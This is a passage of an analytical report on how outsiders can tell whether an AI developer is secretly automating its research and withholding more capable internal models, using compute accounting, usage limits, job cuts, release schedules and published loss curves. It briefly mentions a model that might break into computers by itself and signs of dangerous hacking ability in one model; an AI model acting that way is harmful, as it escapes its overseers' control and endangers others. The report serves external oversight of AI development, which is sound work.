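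Other witnesses help if they know the facts independently. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This was good confirmation of Coxon's claim about what people at the company believed, because Hubinger was reporting his own belief. If the claim had been about a secret model, his agreement would have added little unless he had seen the model himself.

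Suppose an insider has a 30% chance of publicly alleging hidden automation at a company that is hiding it, and a 10% chance at one that isn't. One allegation then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the estimated probability of hidden automation from, say, 10% to 25%. A second allegation, from someone on another team who has not spoken to the first person, would raise it to 50%. If the second person is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 25%.

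A specific claim is more useful than a general one because someone can disprove it if it is wrong. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. Tech Brew relays The New Yorker's report that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is wrong, the company could show it by publishing its allocation records. A statement that OpenAI doesn't care enough about safety is too vague to confirm or refute.

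A useful claim about research automation might give the month a model began doing research inside the company, or the share of chips that its agents were using. Outsiders could compare the date with the model's later release documents and ask an evaluator with inside access about the share of chips. An insider who correctly told a journalist about an unannounced model months before its release would also deserve more trust on claims that nobody could check yet.

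Documents are usually even better evidence. Records of agents running experiments, or internal messages in which researchers discuss the results, would show outsiders what an employee saw as well as what they concluded. One screenshot is easy to fake, but a long series of messages is much harder to fake if it agrees with events the forger could not have known about. Confidentiality agreements matter most for documents, because an employee who describes a fear in general terms risks little, while one who copies internal records may lose their job and face a lawsuit, depending on how far the law protects whistleblowers. Outsiders should therefore expect many more warnings like Coxon's than documents, even if a developer is hiding something.

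## Testing a claim that capacity is short or costs must be cut

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal documents, so they often have to judge a visible change by the company's own explanation. A developer that limits customers' usage will usually blame a chip shortage, and one that dismisses staff or drops a product may say it has to control costs. Both explanations are often true, and outsiders can test them against public information.

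### How short capacity was in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared how much text the world's AI chips could produce with the demand for it, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It estimated supply by assuming that Kimi K2.6, a large open model, ran on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second if the model read 8,000 tokens for each request, but only 500 million if it read 128,000, as it might in a long coding task.

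The researchers estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. For the top figure, they assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as some engineers at Apple, who may reportedly spend up to $300 a day. The chips could have met five times that top figure if requests were short, but only an eighth of it if they were long.

The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so demand that began at a third of supply would catch up in about a year. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are highly uncertain, partly because token counts combine large and small models and models keep getting cheaper to run. Still, a shortage in 2026 was likely, and it would have been worst for the long requests that AI agents make. A developer's research agents therefore compete with its customers' agents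 for the scarcest kind of capacity.

Google's treatment of Meta is good evidence that the shortage was real. In June the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits also affected other clients and that Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Google declined to comment, so it was not offering the shortage as a public excuse, and it was turning away business from a customer with plenty of money.

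Ordinary subscribers saw their limits change often. OpenAI removed a five-hour usage cap in the summer and restored it for ChatGPT Plus subscribers in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints. Anthropic's weekly quotas reset at irregular times. Some resets gave users extra capacity, but users found it hard to plan their work around them.

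The timing is mixed evidence on whether OpenAI's research agents caused its cap. The agents' working time more than tripled relative to that of human staff between June and mid-August, but OpenAI had lifted the cap for part of that summer. The amount of inference used is more informative. If the research organisation had 2,000 members who used an average of $2,000 of inference a day, they would use about $1 billion a year at the prices customers pay. Both figures are guesses, though $2,000 is between the reported median of $600 and the $7,000 that the heaviest users exceeded. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025 as $16.3 billion, and it has grown since. The agents' inference was therefore probably too small to cause a shortage by itself, though this estimate leaves out the experiments that the agents ran.

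Honest companies also limit customers' usage when chips are scarce. In the earlier example with a real shortage, a usage limit raised the estimated chance of heavy hidden automation only from 10% to about 13%. An observer therefore needs to know whether a company's shortage is real and, if so, what is causing it.

### Checks on a claimed shortage

It makes sense to start with statements from the company's rivals, which are free to read. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, an article from the spring of 2026, reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. Anthropic had changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours. If several companies are rationing, another company's claim of a shortage is easy to believe.

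But rivals may be automating their research at the same time, and their agents all draw on one global supply of chips. We can check whether this could explain a general shortage by comparing the developers' computing power with the whole market's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic a little over 1 million. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million. Even if both developers had given half of their chips to research agents, most of the world's AI chips would have been used for something else.

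Outages are also worth checking, because staging them as a cover story would be expensive and annoy customers. Alderson recorded in early 2026 that Anthropic's chatbot site had been up for 98.92% of the previous 30 days, which means nearly eight hours of downtime. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* counts five major outages at the company in March 2026. Faulty software can also cause outages, so they support a claim of shortage without proving it.

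When customers want more than a company can supply, it can charge more, and Epoch AI expected the price of using large models to rise. Subscriptions hide some of this increase. If a company halves the quota on a $20 plan and keeps the price at $20, each token costs a heavy user twice as much. The rental price of chips is better evidence because the developer doesn't set it. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of its compute bill, under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Anthropic said this compute cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company that pays extra for half of its compute probably needs more chips, but the price doesn't show whether it needs them for customers or for research agents.

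Limits should also ease when new capacity opens. Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity as dedicated data centres open, so outsiders will be able to check whether customers get more then. They should check quickly, because if demand grows tenfold a year, or about 21% a month, customers would use up a 50% increase in capacity in a little over two months. If limits don't loosen even for a few weeks, that suggests the new chips went elsewhere.

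The time of day when limits apply can also help test the claim. Customer demand rises and falls, while agents can work all night, so limits that apply only at peak hours fit a shortage of capacity for customers. One user's complaint about reaching a limit at 4 a.m. Eastern time is weak evidence of anything unusual, because although he expected little activity then, it is mid-morning in much of Europe.

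A company that is short of chips should not have many to rent out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers had noticed AI start-ups quietly renting out servers, apparently because they had committed to too many. Such surpluses can have an innocent cause. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has promised to pay for its capacity while its customers can leave at any time. A developer with contracts like these could go from a shortage of chips to a surplus within months.

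A company can ration chips and rent them out at the same time. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, and presumably could not take it back to serve Meta without breaking a contract. A rental casts the most doubt on a claimed shortage if the developer signed it after imposing the limits and the chips are modern enough to run its main models. The absence of rentals is not reassuring, because a developer with thousands of research agents can always use spare chips itself.

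The last check is whether total compute is growing faster than customers' use. Revenue is the closest public substitute for use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026. Compute spending was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier, and revenue was 14 times as high. We would expect the opposite if research agents were crowding out customers. The quarterly figures are less tidy:

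| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

(The first row comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.)

In the third quarter, compute spending grew by about 77% and revenue by only 47%. An observer might suspect that research agents were using the difference, but Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic mainly blamed the $5 billion of costly short-term compute. That would explain the whole gap if short-term compute cost 50% more than ordinary compute. At ordinary prices, the quarter's total compute would then have cost $8.2 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, which matches the growth in revenue. If short-term compute cost only 20% more,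 total compute would still have grown by about 62%, and the explanation would cover only half of the gap. These estimates assume that Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter. An investor who could ask the company one question about its shortage might ask how much more the short-term compute cost.

### What Anthropic's prospectus leaves out

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best public account of how a leading developer divides its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion the company spent in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

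The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to customers seems to have fallen. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, which made customers' share about 40% of the total. But customers did not necessarily get less as their share fell. Each dollar spent on inference for them brought in about $1.70 of revenue in 2025 and at least $5.50 in early 2026. Anthropic may have been charging more for what its chips produced or running its models more efficiently, and either would allow it to serve a growing business with a smaller share of its compute.

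R&D World gives Anthropic's total R&D spending for the half-year as $9.74 billion. Garfinkle's figure of about $9.7 billion for model-development compute is larger than the company's whole compute bill, so it is probably this total, which includes staff. If about $6 billion of the compute spending went to research, the annual rate of spending on research compute was around $12 billion, not the $19 billion that Garfinkle's figure implied. Compute would then be about 62% of research spending. This percentage is the capital share, one of the fourteen metrics Chan and colleagues propose.

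Research money pays for experiments at many scales as well as the final training run, which Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes as the last step of a long process. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If Anthropic resembles them, most of its research compute goes to work that agents could take over.

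The table below shows two versions of a company with Anthropic's totals. Human researchers design nearly all of the experiments in one version, and agents design most of them in the other. The amounts within research are invented.

| Half-year compute | Mostly human-designed experiments | Mostly agent-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Experiments that people design | $3.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
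| Experiments that agents design | $0.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Inference for research agents | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| **All research** | **$6.0 billion** | **$6.0 billion** |
| Serving customers | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| **Total compute** | **$8.9 billion** | **$8.9 billion** |

In the second version, agents design eight times as much experimental work and use four times as much inference. Yet if the two companies have the same staff and sales, they report the same revenue, compute spending, research spending and operating loss. Both sets of accounts are accurate, but an outsider could not tell from them which company had automated its research.

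Customers would not notice either, because the agents took their chips from human-designed experiments. Usage limits are a useful sign of automation only when agents take capacity that customers would otherwise have used, so the absence of limits doesn't rule it out.

### Shortages that a company chooses

A developer can change how it divides its chips between research and customers. In March 2025 ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour after people discovered that it could imitate the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Sam Altman said OpenAI had to do "a lot of unnatural things", and UncoverAlpha recounts that it borrowed computing capacity from its research division to serve the new users.

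In the example above, moving 10% of the research compute would free $600 million of compute for customers and increase their capacity by about a fifth. A developer that announced a shortage without doing this would be telling the truth about the shortage, but it would also have decided that its research was worth more than serving those customers. In practice, the company couldn't move every chip so easily, because some customers reach its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no power to reassign the chips that serve them.

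An observer should therefore ask how the division changed before the limits appeared. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal inference with inference for customers, because both tend to rise as a company grows. If each doubled in the six months before a new limit, growth is a good explanation. If internal inference rose fivefold while inference for customers doubled, the company's own agents probably contributed a lot to the shortage. The comparison can mislead, because a more efficient model can cut the compute needed for one of the two uses. But a company could answer with two percentages, without revealing anything about its methods.

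Usage limits are moderately hard to mask on the cost-of-suppression scale. If research agents were taking $1 billion of capacity a year from customers, Anthropic could replace it by renting more chips, which would cost about 5% of its yearly research spending. Masking would become hard if it had to continue for more than a year, and during a severe shortage the company might not find enough chips at any price. The limits are easy to explain away, because a vague statement about high demand would nearly always have been true in 2026.

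### Job cuts, hiring freezes and withdrawn products

Cost cutting is also a plausible explanation. A developer has to pay for its chips whether or not customers keep buying, so even a fast-growing company may want to save money elsewhere. But AI developers have cut jobs and slowed hiring for several other reasons.

In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division after recruiting more than 50 researchers and engineers. Meta called the freeze basic organisational planning. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the same division. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The cuts affected an older research group and teams working on products and infrastructure. They did not affect the new group building Meta's most advanced models, and that group continued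 to hire.

In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 people who labelled and sorted training data, according to Business Insider. xAI said it was moving to specialists in fields such as science and finance, and planned to hire ten times as many of them.

OpenAI was more open about the effect of AI on its workforce. In January 2026, Altman said the company would slow its hiring because it expected to do much more with fewer people. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Both reports can be true, because a company can hire fewer people than it would have without AI and still grow quickly. An observer can therefore learn little from whether total headcount is rising or falling.

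Chan and colleagues expect that headcount may rise before full automation. They recommend counting researchers separately from sales, legal and product staff, and breaking the count down by team. A developer that hired 3,000 salespeople while its pretraining team shrank by half would look like an ordinary growing company if outsiders counted only total headcount.

Anthropic's staff costs are also easy to misread. Dina reports that they fell about 8%, from $1.857 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.711 billion in the third. The drop came from some share options that had fully vested, so their cost no longer appeared in the accounts. Claude was leading a growing share of the company's research at the time, so someone looking for signs of automation might have mistaken this for one. Staff costs were still 3.5 times what they had been a year earlier.

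The ratio of compute to staff costs is no better a guide over such short periods. Anthropic spent about $4.20 on compute for every dollar of staff costs in the third quarter of 2025, $3.00 in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.80 in the third. The vested options and the expensive short-term compute account for roughly half of the last increase, if that compute cost 50% more than usual, and larger training runs could account for the rest. The increase therefore need not mean that the company is replacing people with machines. A steady rise over two or three years would be much harder to attribute to such causes.

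Companies can also drop products for similar reasons. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* mentions OpenAI's decision to scrap its video-generation model in the spring of 2026 among the effects of scarce computing power. That explanation is plausible because video takes a lot of computation, and a company short of chips should first drop products that earn little per chip. If it dropped a profitable product that used few chips, a shortage would be a poor explanation. Outsiders would still not know whether the freed chips went to other customers or to research, but they could check whether limits on the company's remaining products eased over the next few weeks.

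### Separating thrift from substitution

Job cuts at a developer have at least three possible explanations. The company may need to spend less, it may have replaced some staff with AI, or it may be cutting staff to pay for chips even though AI can't yet do their work. The third is easy for an outsider to overlook, and it looks just like the second in the company's accounts, because in both cases spending on people falls while spending on compute rises.

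| What to check | Saving money | Substituting AI for staff | Cutting staff to pay for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which roles go | Mostly in unprofitable products, marketing and administration | Junior engineers, data workers and people who monitor experiments | Wherever the savings are largest |
| Compute spending | Flat or falling | Rising | Rising |
| Who is hired next | Few people in any role | Research scientists and people who direct or check agents | Few people, except to build and run data centres |
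| The work that the staff did | It slows or stops | It continues at the same pace or faster | It slows or stops |

The last row is the most informative because it distinguishes substitution from the other two explanations. If a developer dismisses half of the engineers who maintain a coding tool and the tool still gets as many updates and fixes as before, someone or something else is doing their work. Outsiders can count updates in public release notes, but they should also look for new contractors, who could be doing the work.

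The cases from 2025 do not look much like substitution. Meta's compute spending was rising, and a week after the October cuts it said it would make at least $70 billion of capital investments that year. But the cuts included experienced researchers, and in 2025 AI was much better at engineers' tasks than at scientists'. A reorganisation after an expensive round of hiring fits the evidence better. The xAI case is closer to substitution, since AI systems can label simple data and the company intended to hire more specialised people next. Still, it planned to replace one kind of human labour with another, and it announced the plan.

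An outsider can check a claim that costs must be cut against the company's finances. Anthropic would have had trouble making such a claim at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, and Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year. But it had lost money on operations in the third quarter and owed far more for future compute than it had in the bank. A cautious finance chief could reasonably want savings, but an outsider should expect them to look first at the compute bill, which was almost six times the cost of staff. If a company in that position said it was dismissing junior engineers to save money while it rented more chips at a premium, cost cutting would be at best part of the explanation.

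An AI developer may also exaggerate how much it has automated. It sells software meant to do people's work, so crediting AI for its own job cuts is good advertising, and it sounds better than admitting that a product failed or that managers hired too many people. An observer should therefore apply the same checks when a company says that AI has replaced its staff. If the work has slowed since the staff left, the claim is probably false.

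## Judging a steady release schedule

A developer whose research had become much faster could still release a slightly better model every two or three months by releasing only part of what it had built. Outsiders would have little reason to question this schedule because it is normal for AI companies, whereas they might ask about usage limits or job cuts.

### How quickly a gap could open

Suppose a company's best internal model and its best released model start out equally capable. Automation then makes its research three times as fast, but the company keeps releasing improvements at the old pace. After 12 months, its internal models have improved as much as they would have in 36 months at the old pace, while its released models have made 12 months of progress. The gap between them is therefore 24 months of progress at the old pace.

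If internal progress runs at *a* times the old pace and releases run at *r* times, the gap between them after *t* months is (*a* − *r*)*t* months of progress at the old pace. Three is a high value for *a*, at the top of METR's range for Anthropic. If releases stay at the old pace (*r* = 1), the gap after a year would be 12 months at METR's central estimate of two, and less than four months at the bottom of the range, 1.3. The pace could still rise, since according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

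Now suppose the company's products start level with its rivals' and the rivals release improvements at 1.5 times the old pace. All columns after the first are in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the speedup | Internal models | Released models | Rivals' released models | Internal-external gap | Company's products behind rivals' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
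| 6 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

After a year, the company's products are six months behind its rivals', and it will lose customers. It could keep up by releasing at 1.5 times the old pace, as its rivals do, but the gap between what it has developed and what it has released would still reach 18 months. To compete, a company has to release only about as much as its rivals do, which may be much less than it has developed.

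### What holding back costs

Holding back may do a company almost no harm in the first few months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 147 in April 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or roughly 13 points a year. But the scores are uncertain. GPT-5.2 Pro's is 155, with a range from 153 to 157, and two points equal about two months of progress at that rate. In the example, the company loses half a month to its rivals every month, so it could hold back for about four months before its lag exceeded the uncertainty in the scores. By then the internal-external gap would already be eight months. Customers might notice sooner, because they try the models on their own work.

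Falling six months behind would be expensive for a company whose customers can easily leave. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion. If the lag cost it a tenth of its sales, it would lose $6.8 billion a year, and any larger loss would make the sign hard to mask on the cost-of-suppression scale. Competition was close that autumn. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted in November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to release any better model it could afford to run.

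A company with a large lead can release at the old pace for a while without selling a worse product than its rivals. If rivals improve at 1.5 times the old pace, they need a year to close a six-month lead and two years to close a one-year lead.

A company that holds back a better model also won't lose customers to its rivals if they hold back too. They don't need to agree to do this, since each might have its own reason, such as fear of theft or a shortage of chips, and feel no pressure from the others to change. An observer who compared one company with the rest would then find nothing unusual. This would be fragile, because the first company to release a much better model would win customers from all the others. It seems more likely with two leading companies than with six.

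### Why honest companies release steadily

Ordinary product planning produces much the same pattern. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a collection of forum posts, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take about three to four months. New models therefore arrive in batches, however quickly researchers have ideas. Businesses that build software on a model have to retest their software whenever the model changes, and many prefer small, predictable updates to large, unexpected ones. A company may also delay a big model because it lacks the chips to serve it.

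Safety testing adds a delay, as it did for GPT-4, and even a constant delay widens the gap when research accelerates.

Many developers also use staged access, in which a model goes to a few testers, then to selected customers and finally to everybody. In 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 in February but held back the full version until November because it feared misuse. It had, however, announced the larger model at the start. Staged access also lets people outside the company use a model before its general release. Willison quotes a feedback letter that one such tester, Theo Browne, sent to OpenAI before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Browne complained that the model had stopped two hours into a task to ask him an incomprehensible question about its own files. A company that wanted to hide what a model could do would have to skip this stage and would lose some useful criticism.

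A steady release schedule has many innocent explanations, so it is weak evidence that a company is holding models back. It is also less reassuring than it looks, because a company hiding heavy automation could hold models back to keep its schedule steady. Suppose that 80% of companies hiding heavy automation would normally speed up their releases, compared with 20% of other companies. If no company held models back, a steady schedule would lower a 10% estimate that a company is hiding heavy automation to 2.7%. If half of the hiding companies that would have sped up kept to their old schedule instead, the estimate would fall only to 7.7%.

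### Mathematics from an unreleased model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president said people might eventually see it as the start of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Later that month, OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that the papers fell into 372 families of results and that the model worked from a list of about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took, on average, about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

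Outsiders learned from this, within five weeks of Astra's release, that the model existed, roughly what it could do and how cheaply it did it. They learned this because OpenAI wanted to tell them. Mathematical results bring prestige, and unlike a new training method they don't help a rival build a better model. If OpenAI had used the model only for its own research, the public record for that autumn would have been one major release in September and an update in November, which looks like an ordinary schedule.

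The week before, a panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. The panel feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies got ahead of everyone else in the field. If developers took this advice, the gap between internal and public models would matter less to mathematicians, but outsiders would lose one of the few ways they have had to see it.

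### OpenAI's loss record

In its second disclosure, on November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each token in a sample, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI used a sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

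GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce the major mathematical results. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

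This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times faster. The forum user gw offers an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems. The company's president had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. Releasing a backlog of human work while putting a backlog of unused chips to use could cause a sharp break in the trend without much help from AI agents. Anyone who attributes the break to automation should first show that these backlogs cannot account for its size.

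The measurement is also open to doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Newer models also divide text into tokens differently, and the measurement may not correct for this.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's products improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference of about 20 months of progress at 13 points a year. A developer that published only its loss during those years would have seemed to have made little progress.

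Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch that year, in which OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indices of capability did not. To explain this, METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The fitted lines leave out OpenAI's unreleased model, so the faster fall happened in models that customers could use. OpenAI was therefore releasing at least part of its progress to customers, but outsiders could not see the break in the trend until the company showed it to them.

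No law required OpenAI to publish the record. Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that developers rarely share such data. An observer can't count on either company to keep publishing, particularly if a future curve would embarrass it or help a rival.

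### Was Anthropic holding back?

METR's review of Anthropic shows the gap more directly because it scored some unreleased models alongside released ones. The forum user dprkay (2026), who redrew the chart, noted in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones. Each pair was probably two versions of the same model. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace and far less than the 24 months in the example.

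The company's faster progress also appears in its public models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of posts begun in 2024, that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public index began to climb about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's scores had done the same in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning later, and that coding agents may have had little to do with this. Whatever the cause, a company that was smoothing its releases would not have let the speedup show.

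This is decent evidence that Anthropic was not holding much back. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

A modest change in releases can also accompany a much larger change inside a company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes chips for testing ideas as well as researchers' labour, and good ideas become harder to find. Allowing for both, she guesses that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster to double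 overall progress. The figure is very uncertain, but an outsider who saw the pace of releases only double could badly underestimate how much of the research AI was doing.

### What accountants know about smooth results

Companies have some freedom over when to report good news, and economists have studied how they use it to smooth earnings, which means shifting profit from strong periods to weak ones so that reported profits grow steadily. A company might set aside too much money for bad debts in a good year and release the excess in a bad one, or postpone repairs to raise profit in a poor quarter.

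For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives and found that 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Of all those surveyed, 52% would make a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. If the people who run AI companies are similar, we should worry about held-back models mainly when a company would lose little by holding them back, as it would with a large lead.

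Researchers detect profit smoothing by comparing profits with cash flow, which is harder to move between periods, as Leuz, Nanda and Wysocki did in a 2003 paper on companies in 31 countries. If a company's cash flow varies widely while its profits hardly change, managers are probably smoothing. In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev instead counted companies by the size of their profits. They found unusually few with small losses and unusually many with small profits, and estimated that 30–44% of companies facing a small loss had turned it into a profit. Auditors also review old estimates, and if a company set aside too much for bad debts in every good year, they have reason to ask why.

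An AI developer's loss record could be compared with its releases, the way an accounting researcher compares cash flow with profits. OpenAI's loss fell abruptly while public measures of capability rose smoothly, a mismatch that an accounting researcher would find suspicious. But withholding models can't explain it, because the lines METR fitted came from released models. The comparison would be more useful if developers regularly published dated loss figures for their unreleased models.

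An important difference from earnings smoothing is that a company's total profits over its life have to match its cash, so profit hidden in one year must appear in another. Nothing similar forces a developer to release a model, so the gap between its internal and released models can keep growing. Auditors also have a legal right to see a company's accounts, and economists can study thousands of companies, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers with a handful of major releases a year. Executives smooth earnings to make their company look safe, but a developer that needs investors usually wants to look like it is progressing quickly.

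### Checking a schedule

A company with a large stock of unreleased progress could choose how big to make each step, so its improvements might be more even than research normally produces. On Epoch AI's list, successive record scores between April 2025 and March 2026 rose by between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Because each score is uncertain by about two points, an observer should compare whole years instead of single releases. The baseline also matters because progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores have grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so a company that kept to the pace of 2025 would already be moving much faster than in 2023. This check may also become less reliable, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for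 AI research are becoming harder to measure.

System cards, the documents on abilities and risks that developers publish with their models, sometimes say when staff first used a model. In the worked example, the capability released in month 3 would be two months old, while the capability released in month 12 would be eight months old, because the company would have reached that level internally in month 4. A growing delay is a better warning than a long but constant one. However, a company could train a new, deliberately weaker model for each release, which would make every first-use date look recent. Observers should therefore ask when any internal model first reached the released model's level.

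Results that no released model can reproduce are harder to dismiss. To check for them, someone could give GPT-6 Astra the problems that OpenAI's unreleased model solved, with the same prompts and three hours of computation each, and count how many Astra solves. The panel of mathematicians has asked companies to publish these details. The comparison should also include the problems the unreleased model failed to solve, because a released model might solve a different few hundred of the 4,000. It also has to be done quickly, because once the proofs are public, later models may be trained on them. Their success would then no longer show when OpenAI's customers got a model as capable as the one its researchers had.

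When a company attributes a delay to safety testing, outsiders can check whether it publishes any. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that it planned to let anyone download, and Sam Altman said it needed more safety testing. The model came out in early August with a paper on how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it for harm, which is the kind of work the company had said the delay was for.

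A developer's reason for delaying a release should also fit how it uses the model in the meantime. It can reasonably keep using the model for research if the danger is misuse by criminals, but running thousands of copies inside the company makes little sense if the model might break into computers by itself. OpenAI's behavior matched its explanation for holding back Astra. When it saw signs in August 2026 that Astra might have dangerous hacking ability, it restricted its own work on the model, and it released Astra 27 days later. An observer should be much more doubtful if a developer says for a year that a model is too dangerous to sell but lets its research agents use it throughout.

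## Tracing computing capacity held by other companies

A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research needs chips to run it, and it usually gets many of them from other companies. Outsiders can therefore learn about the developer's computing capacity from those companies, which take no part in its research and have less reason to keep its capacity secret.

### Four ways to use another company's chips

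The largest deals are cloud contracts, in which a developer pays for capacity in data centres that the provider also uses for itself and its other customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and that it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

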